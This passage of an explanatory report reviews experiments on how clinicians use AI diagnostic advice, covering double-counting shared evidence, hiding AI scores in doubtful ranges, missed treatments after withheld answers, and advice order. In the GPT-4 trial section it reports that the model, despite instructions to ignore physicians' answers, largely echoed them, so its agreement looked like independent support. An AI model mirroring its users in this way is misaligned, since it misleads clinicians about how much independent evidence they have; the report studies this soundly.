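Radiologists may instead have gone wrong because they took the AI's inflated scores literally. None of the three accounts covers this explanation, since each assumes that radiologists know how strong the evidence from a given score is. A radiologist who took the scores literally could make this mistake even if she understood that the AI had read the same image. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether the radiologists reasoned badly or reasoned well from mistaken beliefs about the AI.

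### When to withhold, assist or automate

Economists call a common form of this mistake correlation neglect. Amin and colleagues use it to work out when a person should see an AI's output at all. Their starting point is a general result:

gain from showing the AI's output = value of what the AI adds − cost of misusing it

The value of the output is what a correct reasoner would gain from it, given what the person already knows. Showing the output does harm if the average gap between the person's judgment and the correct reasoner's is larger than this value. This holds for any kind of mistake and for several standard ways of scoring predictions, including squared error.

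Finding the switch points takes stronger assumptions. Amin and colleagues treat the evidence about a case as a large pool of small, equally informative clues with normally distributed errors. The clinician and the AI each have some of these clues, and the overlap is the share of the AI's clues that the clinician already has. The clinician estimates a quantity, and her penalty is the square of her error. She knows how precise each source is but assumes the sources are independent. A stronger AI has more clues, but the overlap stays the same because the new clues come at random from the same pool.

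The table applies their formulas to a case in which the clinician's own evidence and what she knew beforehand are equally precise. It expresses the AI's precision as a multiple of hers.

| Overlap | Clinician alone is best | Clinician with AI is best | AI alone is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | Never | Below 1.55 | Above 1.55 |
| 67% | Below 0.68 | 0.68 to 1.10 | Above 1.10 |
| 85% | Below 1 | Never | Above 1 |

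When the overlap is less than half, most of what the AI offers is new, and even a weak AI helps. Above half, a weak AI does harm because the clinician counts the shared clues twice and gets little in return. The AI begins to help her once its precision exceeds

(2 × overlap − 1) × (precision of her prior knowledge + precision of her own evidence)

As the overlap grows, this point rises and the point at which the AI does better alone falls. In this case the two points meet at an overlap of 75%, and above that assistance is never the best choice.

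A radiologist and an AI that read the same X-ray probably use much of the same information, so the bottom row may be the closest to the chest X-ray experiment. That row agrees with the finding that a hospital should send few cases to a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. However, because the theory averages over all of an AI's outputs, a hospital can use it to decide whether to show its radiologists a particular AI, but not which of that AI's scores to hide. The case for withholding scores in the middle range still depends on the experiment.

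The theory also implies that a strong enough AI will do better alone than with a clinician who keeps making this mistake. The lung pathology trial, in which the AI alone outperformed the pathologists it assisted, fits this pattern. But the fixed overlap is a strong assumption. An AI that gained access to laboratory results or earlier scans would use different clues, and the switch points would move.

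### Trust can make double-counting worse

*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to yes-or-no decisions and adds a weight for trust, which plays the same role as b. The main version of the model assumes both answers are equally likely beforehand, which is far from true of most diagnoses.

Low trust partly protects a person from a weak AI. If she ignores the overlap and gives the AI full weight, a weak AI can make her less accurate once the overlap passes 50%. If she gives it half weight, the overlap has to pass 75%. But she also gains less from a strong AI. At an overlap of 50%, a person who gives the AI half weight does worse with its help than the AI does alone once it is 1.41 times as capable as she is. If she gives it full weight, that threshold rises to 1.62 times.

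Kong and colleagues tested the theory on data from ChatBench, an experiment in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with one of two older language models. Accuracy rose from 61% to 82%, although the workers gave the AI only 0.285 of the weight they should have. This is close to the 0.26 for radiologists, but the setting was very different. The estimated overlap was only 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for the weaker Llama-3.1-8b, so double-counting could cause little error. From the data, Kong and colleagues could rule out that workers ignored the overlap completely, but could not tell how much of it they noticed.

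Trusting the AI more helped only with the stronger model, GPT-4o. Kong and colleagues simulated a rule that chose whichever answer, the worker's or the AI's, was more likely to be right. The rule raised accuracy by 2.6 percentage points with GPT-4o but lowered it by 1.4 points with Llama, probably because the workers could read Llama's answers and spot some of the bad ones. A radiologist who sees only a number can't do this. Kong and colleagues warn that their estimates may not apply to medicine, and they suggest using data from the chest X-ray experiment to measure overlap and trust among radiologists. Those measurements would be a much better guide for a hospital.

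### If training could correct the mistake

In Amin and colleagues' theory, a clinician who corrects perfectly for evidence shared with the AI is at least as accurate with the AI as without it, and the two together are at least as accurate as the AI alone. A hospital would then have no reason to hide the AI's score from a clinician who was reading the scan anyway. Even a partial correction would widen the range in which assistance is the best choice.

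Training that only encouraged clinicians to trust the AI could make their judgments worse. In the worked example, it might move the radiologist from 17% towards 30%, when the right answer was 8%. She would instead need to learn how the AI tends to score X-rays that look to her like this one, and how those patients turn out. The fifty sample X-rays that participants studied beforehand are unlikely to have been enough to teach this.

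Amin and colleagues suggest two other remedies: designing displays that separate what is new in the AI's output from what the clinician already knows, or training the AI to predict what clinicians miss instead of what they already see. A hospital could also use software to combine the radiologist's own probability with the AI's score. Agarwal and colleagues caution that radiologists might then change what they report to influence the final answer, but did not test how large that effect would be.

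## The knee MRI study: a proposal to hide AI answers in the doubtful range

A hospital that can't wait for better training or displays can take the simpler step of hiding the AI's answer wherever showing it does more harm than good. Wang, Ding and colleagues proposed this in *Artificial intelligence suppression as a strategy to mitigate artificial intelligence automation bias* (2023). They tested an AI that looks for ruptures of the anterior cruciate ligament (ACL), a common sports injury, on knee MRI scans. The doctors, scans and AI were all different from those in the chest X-ray experiment, whose first version appeared the same year, but Wang and colleagues also found harm when the AI's score was in the middle range.

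### Forty clinicians read 200 scans twice

The 40 clinicians came from 20 hospitals. Nine were senior sports medicine experts, 16 were still training in sports medicine, and 15 were orthopaedic specialists with no systematic training in it. Each diagnosed the same 200 knees twice, once with the AI and once without it. The researchers randomised which round came first and left 14 days between rounds to reduce the chance that clinicians would remember a scan. In both rounds, the clinicians also saw the patient's history and physical examination results.

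The study used the diagnosis made after the operation as the standard for patients who had surgery. Two senior surgeons and a radiologist diagnosed the rest. The standard is therefore firmer for the surgical patients than in the chest X-ray experiment, where the expert panel had no surgical findings.

The AI gave a diagnosis and a confidence figure. The researchers had calculated that figure by dividing the AI's scores into nine bands and checking how often its diagnosis was right in each band on 2,273 earlier scans. A confidence of 25% meant the AI had been right on a quarter of the scans in that band. A coloured bar showed when its confidence was low. Before the test, the researchers showed the clinicians examples of correct and incorrect AI diagnoses and told them not to rely on the AI completely, especially when its confidence was low.

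### A large gain, and some judgments made worse

With the AI, the clinicians' average accuracy rose from 87.2% to 96.4%, and their average time per scan fell from 14.0 to 9.4 seconds. The orthopaedic specialists without sports medicine training improved most, from 79.0% to 95.5%, while the experts went from 96.5% to 98.2%. The clearest improvement was fewer false positives, with specificity rising from 86.8% to 97.4%. Sensitivity rose only from 90.9% to 93.8%, which could be due to chance.

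Wang and colleagues then compared each clinician's two answers for each scan, 8,000 pairs in total. They counted a "correcting event" when the AI was right and the clinician changed a wrong diagnosis to the right one. They counted a "misleading event", their measure of automation bias, when the AI was wrong and the clinician changed a right diagnosis to a wrong one. There were 833 correcting events and 132 misleading ones. The misleading events made up 45.5% of the 290 errors that clinicians made with the AI. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, a 2026 review, recommends counting both kinds of event for thyroid tools, since counting only corrections would hide the harm.

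The full results, converted to judgments per 1,000, show how the clinicians responded to good and bad advice.

| AI's diagnosis | Clinician's diagnosis without AI | Judgments per 1,000 | Of these, right with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 802 | 799 |
| Right | Wrong | 107 | 104 |
| Wrong | Right | 70 | 53 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 21 | 8 |

The AI was right about 91% of the time, so clinicians who used it did better on average than either the AI or clinicians alone. That did not happen in the chest X-ray experiment or the lung pathology trial. Clinicians corrected 97% of their initial mistakes when the AI was right, but they also abandoned about a quarter of their initially correct answers when it was wrong.

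The last row is a reason for caution about the 132 misleading events. When clinicians who had been wrong without the AI saw a wrong AI diagnosis, they were right on 8 of 21 occasions. The AI's advice can hardly explain these corrections, so some diagnoses probably change from one reading to the next regardless of the AI. Some of the changes from right to wrong may have happened for the same reason.

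The researchers also interviewed 20 of the clinicians, all of whom denied that the AI had misled them. "The mistakes of the AI are obvious," one said. Asking clinicians therefore can't show a hospital whether its AI misleads them.

### Where the harm lay

Most of the corrections came at extreme scores, below 0.0007 or above 0.99, and the clinicians' accuracy with the AI reached 100% at both ends of the scale. When the score was between about 5% and 53%, they were less accurate with the AI than without it, even though their screens showed a confidence of 25% for that range and the researchers had warned them that diagnoses at that level were highly unreliable.

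Taken literally, a confidence of 25% means that the AI's diagnosis is right a quarter of the time. If the AI was choosing only between "rupture" and "no rupture", that is good evidence for the opposite diagnosis. Clinicians should then have leaned away from the AI's answer, but they became less accurate, so many of them probably leaned towards it. Radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment made a similar mistake when they raised their estimates after seeing scores that should have lowered them. An alternative to hiding the answer would be to show the diagnosis that has usually been right at that score, but Wang and colleagues did not test this.

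"Doubtful" here describes the AI's score, not the patient's clinical risk or the clinician's own uncertainty.

### How the rule chooses which answers to hide

Wang and colleagues wanted a rule that software could apply from the AI's score alone. They gave each of the 8,000 pairs of answers a value of 0 for a misleading event, 2 for a correcting event and 1 for anything else. They fitted an ordinal logistic regression, a statistical model for ordered outcomes, to these values. Its inputs were the AI's score, the clinician's level of training and the difficulty of the scan, measured by how many of the 40 clinicians got it wrong without the AI. They allowed the effect of the score to rise and fall along the scale, because both very low and very high scores might help.

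From the model's predictions, they drew one curve for the chance that the AI's answer would correct a clinician at each score and another for the chance that it would mislead her. The rule is to hide the answer when

chance of misleading > chance of correcting

The curves crossed at scores of 0.10 and 0.88, so the software would hide answers with scores between those points and show the rest. Only 16 of the 200 scans fell in that range.

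This range differs from the one where the clinicians had been less accurate with the AI. The rule would show the AI's answer at a score of 0.07, where they had done worse with it, and hide it at 0.70, where they had not. The mismatch is probably because the model fits smooth curves to very few scans in the middle of the scale, which makes the crossing points imprecise. The crossing points also varied with the clinicians' training, from 0.03 and 0.79 for the experts to 0.13 and 0.89 for the orthopaedic specialists without sports medicine training.

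Another hospital could not simply copy these numbers. In the chest X-ray experiment, the harm occurred between 0.2 and 0.6 on a different AI's scale. Even for the same injury, the range would need updating as the software improves. The AI in the knee study was less accurate than the sports medicine experts, but de Oliveira, Zotter and colleagues (2026) report in *Artificial intelligence demonstrates comparable diagnostic accuracy to radiologists* that AI now detects ACL tears on MRI about as well as radiologists do.

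### Why the 41.7% cut in automation bias is a simulation

Wang and colleagues simulated the rule by combining diagnoses from the two actual rounds, so no clinician worked under it. They used each clinician's diagnosis with the AI for the 184 scans outside the range, and the same clinician's diagnosis without the AI for the 16 scans inside it.

| | AI always shown | AI hidden on 16 scans | Change |
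|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading events | 132 | 77 | −41.7% |
| Correcting events | 833 | 806 | −3.2% |
| All errors | 290 | 265 | −8.6% |

The 41.7% fall in misleading events is partly a result of how they are defined. In every such event the clinician was right without the AI, so restoring her unassisted answer always removes the event. The change in total errors is more informative, and it is modest. Accuracy would rise from about 96.4% to 96.7%, or roughly three fewer errors per 1,000 readings.

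Even that estimate assumes that clinicians who know the AI has withheld its answer will decide just as they would if the hospital had no AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) list the knee study among several that rely on this assumption, which they tested on clinicians in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*.

The researchers also chose the range and judged it on the same 200 scans. If the range fits chance features of those scans, it will look better on them than on new ones. The 16 hidden scans produced 640 pairs of answers, but those answers are not independent, because a scan that misleads one clinician is likely to mislead others. If a single scan had misled 20 of the 40 clinicians, it would account for more than a third of the 55 misleading events that the rule removed. It would be fairer to choose the range on one set of scans and test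 it on another, preferably with different clinicians.

Two of the researchers worked for Beijing Yizhun Medical AI, and three held a patent on the model. The researchers argue that changing how clinicians use an AI is cheaper than improving the AI, a conclusion that favors its developers. The claim may still be true, but these ties are another reason to want an independent test.

### What hiding the answers would cost

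In the simulation, the rule removed 55 misleading events and lost 27 corrections. That seems worthwhile if all errors are equally bad, but they may not be, because a missed rupture leaves an injury untreated and a false alarm could lead to an unnecessary operation. In the least favourable case, all 27 lost corrections would be missed ruptures and all 55 avoided errors would be false alarms. Hiding the answers would then do more harm than good if a missed rupture were more than about twice as bad as a false alarm. The real mix is probably less extreme, but a hospital would need to know it before adopting the rule.

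The rule would also leave most of the automation bias in place. Of the 132 misleading events, 77 (58%) happened at scores the rule would still show. In these cases, the AI's diagnosis was wrong even though its score was closer to one end of the scale, so no rule that hides only the middle range can prevent them.

Hiding answers might even make these cases worse. Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026) warn in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* that clinicians may trust the answers they see more if they learn that the AI's likely errors are hidden. They also say clinicians might instead start to ignore an AI that gives answers only some of the time.

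Brown and colleagues criticise the knee study for not assessing how hiding answers affects the combined performance of clinicians and AI. Wang and colleagues did estimate the change in total errors, but they could not say when hiding would help in other settings. To explore that, Brown and colleagues simulated emergency doctors using records from two American hospitals. A second program, the auditor, hid the AI's predictions when it rated them as likely to be wrong or uncertain.

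The results depended on whether the doctors or the AI were more accurate on their own. At Vanderbilt University Medical Center, the doctors' discharge decisions predicted who would return within 30 days better than a realistic AI did, with an AUC (ranking accuracy) of 0.905 compared with 0.814. Showing every prediction lowered the simulated doctors' AUC to 0.814, and hiding the suspect ones restored it to between 0.905 and 0.914. At triage, the AI was better at predicting which patients would die or need intensive care, with an AUC of 0.868 compared with the doctors' 0.772. Showing every prediction raised the doctors' AUC to 0.796, but hiding some raised it only to between 0.773 and 0.784.

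These doctors were also simulated, and they followed simple rules, such as accepting the AI's prediction only when it was worse than their own. But the pattern fits the knee study. The sports medicine experts were more accurate than the AI, and hiding its answers in the doubtful range cut their errors by an estimated 12.1%. The orthopaedic specialists without sports medicine training were much less accurate than the AI, and their errors fell by an estimated 5.2%. Hiding answers is less useful in a hospital whose clinicians are less accurate than its AI, and it withholds more answers that would have corrected their mistakes.

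One way to lose fewer corrections is to take the clinician's own answer into account. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, had already tried this outside medicine. They asked online workers to estimate the chance that defendants released before trial would break the terms of their release. Software used each worker's first estimate to predict whether the AI's would be more accurate, and showed the AI's estimate only if so. Noti and Chen trained the software on 6,250 predictions from an earlier experiment and tested it on new workers and new defendants, which avoids the knee study's problem of choosing and judging a rule on the same data.

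The software showed workers the AI's estimate in 37% of cases. These workers scored 0.781 on a scale where 1 is perfect, slightly better than the 0.770 for workers who always saw the AI's estimate after making their own, and better than the 0.719 for workers who never saw it. But they missed about 51% of the defendants who went on to break their terms, compared with about 42% when the AI's estimate was always shown. In a medical setting where a missed case is the more harmful error, that could outweigh the gain in the average score.

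## Testing what clinicians do when the AI's answer is hidden

The knee MRI study assumed that when the AI's answer is withheld, clinicians act as they would without AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this assumption on 259 clinicians in a study they released in August 2025. When the researchers hid the AI's wrong predictions, diagnoses were about as accurate as they were without AI, but the clinicians more often failed to treat patients who needed treatment.

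### Explanations did not protect clinicians from a biased AI

An earlier experiment by the same group shows why a hospital might hide bad advice instead of trusting clinicians to spot it. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs suddenly cannot keep up with the body's needs. For each patient, they judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) each were to be a cause.

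Without AI, the clinicians got 73.0% of diagnoses right. They then saw six cases with AI predictions, three from a standard model and three from models that the researchers deliberately biased. One biased model, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, predicted a high chance of pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. The standard model raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points (95% confidence interval 7.2 to 15.5), to 61.7%. The Hospitalist reports that this loss came mainly from lower specificity, so the added errors were mostly diagnoses of diseases that the patients did not have.

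Half of the clinicians also saw a heatmap with each prediction, showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced the AI most. US regulators had hoped that such explanations would let clinicians catch an AI's mistakes. The heatmap for the age-biased model highlighted features such as low bone density instead of the lungs, and the researchers expected clinicians to notice. Accuracy with these heatmaps was only 63.9%, 2.3 points higher than without them, and the difference could easily be due to chance (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2).

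AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that two-thirds of the participants did not know that an AI could be biased by patients' demographics, so many may not have known what to look for. Heatmaps are also crude explanations, because they show where the AI found its evidence but not how it used it. Better explanations might work, but a hospital can't rely on these.

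### How the researchers hid the AI's answers

The 2025 experiment used the same illness and the same three possible causes, and a patient could have more than one. Each clinician diagnosed nine patients and chose their treatments. The cases came from 45 real patients, and at least four physicians reviewed each patient's record to set the diagnostic standard.

Every clinician worked through the first three cases without AI. For the other six, the researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see all of the AI's predictions and 134 to see only some of them. The AI scored each disease from 0 to 100 using the patient's chest X-ray and health record, and a score of 50 or more meant the disease was probably present.

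The researchers chose which predictions to hide by checking them against the correct diagnoses. Of the 135 predictions, three for each patient, they picked 28 to hide, only 10% of which were correct. They showed everyone the other 107, 91% of which were correct. This let them study how clinicians respond to a withheld answer without also testing whether software can pick the right answers to withhold.

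The 2025 experiment is close to a best case for hiding AI answers, because a hospital would have to know the diagnoses in advance to choose this well which ones to hide. *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) tested whether medical language models decline to answer questions that lack important information. The model abstained in only about 13% of the cases where human reviewers thought it should. Language models differ from AI that scores X-rays, but the result suggests that a real system might leave a lot of bad advice on the screen.

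The experiment also hid wrong predictions, which is different from hiding those in the middle range. The researchers did not sort cases by the AI's score, the patient's clinical risk or the clinician's own doubt. The experiment shows how clinicians react to a missing answer, but not which answers a hospital should hide.

When the AI withheld its prediction for a disease, clinicians learned that it had deferred to them, and they still saw its scores for the other diseases. Before starting, they had to answer a question about what a deferral meant. The correct answer was that the AI's prediction could be positive or negative, and that they should make their own assessment. Anyone who chose another answer could not continue.

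### Accuracy recovered, but missed treatments did not

The table covers only the diseases for which the AI's predictions were mostly wrong. "Missed" is the share of patients with the disease whom clinicians failed to diagnose or treat. "False" and "unneeded" are shares of patients without the disease.

| | No AI | Wrong predictions shown | Wrong predictions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 63% | 53% | 62% |
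| Missed diagnoses | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| False diagnoses | 28% | 44% | 21% |
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Missed treatments | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Showing the wrong predictions clearly did harm, lowering accuracy by 10 points for diagnosis and 12 for treatment. Hiding them restored almost all of the lost accuracy in diagnosis but less than half of it in treatment. The remaining gap in treatment, 55% against 62%, was not statistically significant, so the experiment leaves open whether overall accuracy suffers. (The paper's abstract gives slightly different accuracy figures of 66%, 56% and 64%, with the same pattern.)

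The balance of errors changed more than the total did. Clinicians missed 31% of needed treatments without AI (95% confidence interval 22% to 42%) and 42% when the AI withheld its answer (31% to 53%), a statistically significant difference. The 35% increase reported in the abstract is relative to the rate without AI. The absolute increase is about 11 more untreated patients for every 100 who needed treatment.

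Missed diagnoses rose from 39% to 46%, but not by a statistically significant amount. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026), a paper on confidence in medical AI, cites the experiment as evidence that clinicians miss more diagnoses and treatments after an AI abstains than with no AI. The evidence is much stronger for treatments than for diagnoses.

Clinicians missed about as many treatments with the wrong predictions hidden (42%) as with them shown (41%). All of the benefit of hiding them came from fewer false diagnoses and unneeded treatments. The similar rates of missed treatment are surprising because the predictions shown were mostly false reassurance. When a patient had the disease and the AI was wrong, the AI had scored the disease as absent.

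Diagnostic accuracy was similar without AI (63%) and with hiding (62%), but a hospital that looked only at accuracy could miss the harm from hiding if untreated pneumonia is much worse than an unnecessary course of antibiotics.

The results were better for diseases whose predictions were not withheld. Clinicians made the right treatment decision for these 76% of the time without AI, 81% when the AI showed all its predictions and 83% when it withheld those for other diseases. So clinicians did not start ignoring an AI that answered only part of the time, which Brown and colleagues had feared they might do. It is harder to tell whether they trusted the remaining answers too much, because the researchers had removed most of the wrong ones.

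### Why clinicians may have missed more treatments

Suppose the AI gives a patient a score of 80 for pneumonia and 15 for heart failure, and withholds its answer on COPD. The clinician may take the missing score as a sign that the AI found no COPD. Or she may focus on pneumonia simply because it is on her screen. This would be availability bias, the tendency to judge things more likely when they come to mind easily. Jabbour and colleagues suggest both explanations, and either could lead her to leave COPD untreated.

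Their experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations, because when one disease's score was hidden, clinicians usually still saw a score for at least one other. A follow-up could withhold all three scores for some patients. If clinicians still missed more treatments, seeing other diseases' scores could not be the reason.

The compulsory question makes a simple misunderstanding less likely, but does not rule it out. A clinician can choose the right definition from a list and still feel, minutes later, that a missing score means the patient has no disease.

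Clinicians may also have read the missing answer as a sign that the case was hard. They rated each case's difficulty on a four-point scale, and the average was 1.17 without AI, 1.20 with all predictions shown, and 1.27 when the AI withheld an answer. A clinician who thinks a case is difficult may delay treatment until she has more information. But the differences in ratings are small, and the researchers did not test them for statistical significance.

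Everyone saw the cases without AI first, so tiredness or haste could also have contributed to the missed treatments in later cases. This problem doesn't affect the comparison between the two AI groups, because the researchers assigned clinicians to them at random. A third group that worked through all nine cases without AI would have made the comparison between a withheld answer and no AI much more reliable.

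Experience with decision support tools may limit the increase in missed treatments when the AI withholds its answer. Missed treatments rose from 35% to 37% among the 78 clinicians who had used such a tool in their practice, and from 30% to 43% among the other 181. Perhaps experienced users had learned not to read much into a missing score. However, they were also older and more likely to be physicians, and the study was too small to compare the groups formally.

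### Would it be better not to announce the hiding?

If the announcement is what misleads clinicians, a hospital might leave the score off the screen without saying so. The closest direct test used wildlife photos. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021), 198 online participants decided whether photos from automatic cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. Software had set these photos aside because the AI's scores fell in a range where people were more likely to be right. For each photo, participants saw no message, a message that the AI had deferred, the AI's prediction, or both the message and the prediction.

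Participants were most accurate (61.9%) when they were told that the AI had deferred but did not see its prediction. With no message, their accuracy was 58.4%. Showing the prediction made them less accurate on average. Bondi and colleagues think the message led people to expect a difficult photo and look harder, though they did not measure effort.

Announcing the missing answer helped in that experiment. The task was much simpler than a hospital diagnosis, because participants answered only one question about each photo and the AI showed either its whole answer or none of it. The experiment therefore could not test whether clinicians neglect a possible disease when the AI's answer about it is hidden but its answer about another is still on the screen. Bondi and colleagues doubt that their exact results would hold for other tasks or for people with more expertise. No experiment has compared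 announced and unannounced hiding among clinicians making several diagnoses at once.

Hiding the AI's answer without telling clinicians would also be hard to keep secret. A clinician who normally sees three scores will notice when there are only two and, without an explanation, will have to guess why. The danger is greater with software that marks only suspicious findings. An unmarked scan there normally means the AI found nothing, so a hidden answer would look like an all-clear.

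A hospital could avoid this by sending the whole case to a clinician who has no AI display. But if it did not tell her that an AI had assessed the patient, it would be withholding information she might reasonably want. She could not ask to see the score or take into account that software had singled out this patient as difficult. If she found out later, she might stop trusting the system, including the answers it does show. The hospital could be more open by explaining the general policy to its staff without marking individual cases, but that would bring back some of the guessing.

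The explanation people receive for withheld advice can also change how they treat later advice. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) studied 455 people who made personal finance decisions with an AI's help. The researchers told some of them in advance that the AI would give advice only when it judged that its input would be beneficial. The AI then withheld advice on two of their eight decisions, although the researchers had chosen those two at random.

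Among people who rated their own financial skills highly, 53.3% of those whose AI had sometimes withheld advice accepted its recommendations on the final two decisions, compared with 38.2% of those whose AI had always given advice. Among everyone else, acceptance was lower when the AI had sometimes withheld advice (68.1% versus 73.4%), but the difference could be due to chance. Wolczynski and colleagues argue that how people interpret an AI's silence depends on the reason they have for it. The advice in this experiment was always sound, so accepting more of it was harmless. In a hospital, confident clinicians might also accept more of the wrong answers that a hiding rule fails to hide.

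### A withheld score still carries information

A rule that hides the middle range has a problem of its own, which is that the missing score tells the clinician roughly what the score was. Suppose an AI reads 1,000 chest X-rays, 100 of which show a particular disease, and the hospital hides every score in the middle range:

| AI score | X-rays | With the disease | Share with the disease |
|---|---|---|---|
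| Low (shown) | 800 | 20 | 2.5% |
| Middle (hidden) | 150 | 45 | 30% |
| High (shown) | 50 | 35 | 70% |

In this example, the chance of disease is 10% before the AI reads the X-ray and 30% once the clinician learns that the hospital has hidden the score, unless something else she knows about the patient changes that. The hidden score is therefore evidence of disease, and a clinician who takes it as reassurance adjusts her estimate in the wrong direction.

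The hospital could tell its clinicians that 30% of past patients with hidden scores had the disease. That would correct the misreading, but it would also in effect show them a rough middle-range score. Clinicians could then treat it as independent evidence, as the radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment seem to have done.

Withholding can still be worthwhile for a hospital that is going to use the AI anyway, because clinicians in the 2025 experiment made fewer errors when the AI withheld bad predictions than when it showed them. There is weaker evidence that withholding returns clinicians to the way they would have worked without AI. Before adopting the knee study's rule, a hospital would need to test it with clinicians who know it is in use, and count missed and unneeded treatments separately.

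## Showing AI advice after the clinician's own judgment

When a hospital withholds an AI's answer, clinicians have to guess what its absence means. The hospital could avoid this by showing every answer, but only after the clinician has recorded her own. It would then also know how sure she was before seeing the AI's answer, and could use that to decide whether to show it. An alert in German breast screening likewise appears only after a radiologist's reading.

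People often give too much weight to what they see first, a bias called anchoring, so a clinician who commits to a view before seeing the AI's answer should be harder to mislead. Two recent experiments tested this by randomly assigning people to see the AI's answer before or after giving their own, and neither found a clear difference in overall accuracy.

### Skin diagnosis: more deference, but similar accuracy

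In the larger experiment, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) at MIT, Columbia and other institutions recruited 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians. The figures below come from their December 2025 preprint, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*.

The lay people judged whether photos showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. The physicians had the harder task of naming up to three possible skin diseases from a photo, without the patient's history. Everyone saw 12 photos. The AI was wrong on two of them for each lay person, and on two or three for a typical physician.

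All participants looked at each photo twice. Some gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer and then gave a final diagnosis. The others saw the AI's answer from the start, gave a diagnosis, and then reconsidered it with the AI's answer hidden.

AI assistance raised lay people's accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8% and the accuracy of physicians' first-choice diagnoses from 11.5% to about 33%. Whether the AI's advice came before or after people's own judgment made little difference to final accuracy, with a gap of 0.5 percentage points for lay people and 2.0 points for physicians. Either gap could easily be due to chance, although the experiment could not rule out a difference of up to 9 points among physicians.

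Xu and colleagues still recommend that clinicians commit to their own judgment before seeing the AI's, because seeing the AI's first seemed to make people more deferential. They called a participant deferential if all of her correct answers were on photos the AI also got right. Among lay people, the deferential share was about 8 percentage points higher when they saw the AI's answer first, but this increase was not statistically significant after adjustment for other differences. Among physicians, the largest increase was 19 percentage points, in the group that also saw a written explanation.

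Answering wrongly on both photos that the AI got wrong is a poor measure of deference in physicians. A physician who is right 11.5% of the time and ignores the AI completely will still get both wrong about 78% of the time, and so look deferential. For a lay person who is right 69.7% of the time, the figure is only 9%.

The same problem affects the finding that wrong advice hardly changed physicians' accuracy. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, describes this as clinicians catching the AI's errors. Expertise may well have helped them, but they also got few cases right without advice, so wrong advice could not lower their accuracy much. Lay people got many more right without advice, and wrong advice lowered their accuracy by 15 to 21 points.

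The AI displayed its confidence with each answer, and participants rated their own. But the researchers did not separately compare the two orders for photos on which the AI or the participant was unsure, so the experiment does not show whether delaying the advice helps in doubtful cases.

### A GPT-4 trial in which the AI copied the clinicians

*From tool to teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 70 American physicians should see AI advice before or after making their own judgment, using written cases based on real patients. GPT-4 had instructions to analyse each case, compare its analysis with the physician's and comment on where the two disagreed.

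In one group, 27 physicians saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. In the other, 43 physicians first answered using ordinary resources such as PubMed and Google. They then pasted their answers into the AI, read its response, and revised or kept their answers. Graders who did not know which group an answer came from scored the diagnoses, the evidence for them and the proposed next steps.

Physicians scored 85% when they saw the AI's advice before making their own judgment and 82% when they saw it afterward, compared with 75% using ordinary resources alone. The AI alone averaged 87%. The 3-point gap between the two orders could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), and the trial was too small to reliably detect a gap under about 10 points. The AI-first group did 8.9% better (1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, although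 the argument for delaying the AI implies that this group should have done worse.

The 75% is the AI-second group's own score before they saw the AI's advice, so part of their improvement may have come from considering the cases a second time. Their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

One reason the AI-second group did no better may be that the AI had seen the physicians' answers. In a sample of 58 cases, its list of diagnoses included all three of the physician's 48% of the time when it went second, but only 3% of the time when it went first. This overlap occurred despite instructions to disregard the physician's answers. The physicians therefore got fewer new ideas from the AI. They may also have taken its agreement as independent support when it was partly repeating their own answers.

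A hospital could prevent this by having the AI finish its analysis before it receives the clinician's answer. Software that scores scans without seeing the radiologist's opinion doesn't have this problem.

Xu and colleagues found a possible effect on deference, but neither study found one on overall accuracy, so the two experiments conflict less than they seem to. Deference also does less harm when the AI is good. GPT-4 alone scored higher than the average physician, so following it usually helped, whereas every lay person in the skin experiment saw two wrong answers by design. Everett and colleagues did not separate out doubtful cases either, and they describe their trial as exploratory.

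### Medical students who abandoned correct answers

A clinician who commits to the right answer may still give it up when the AI disagrees. *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happened among 257 medical students in China. The questions were about which drug to prescribe, although the paper calls them diagnostic.

Each student read 15 cases and divided 100 percentage points among five drugs. The student then saw advice from GPT-4o, which was right 73.4% of the time, and divided the points again. Every student divided the points before seeing the advice, so the experiment did not test the effect of that order. The researchers varied whether the advice came with a written explanation, and whether it named one drug or gave two with probabilities.

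When the AI was wrong, even students who had initially favoured the right drug gave that drug an average of only 35.7 points after seeing the advice, and 21.3 if the advice came with an explanation. Some shift toward the AI's advice was reasonable, because the AI was more accurate than the students, who had scored 61.7% on a preliminary test. But even without explanations, they shifted too far, changing their answers as if the AI were 84% accurate when it was right and 76% accurate when it was wrong.

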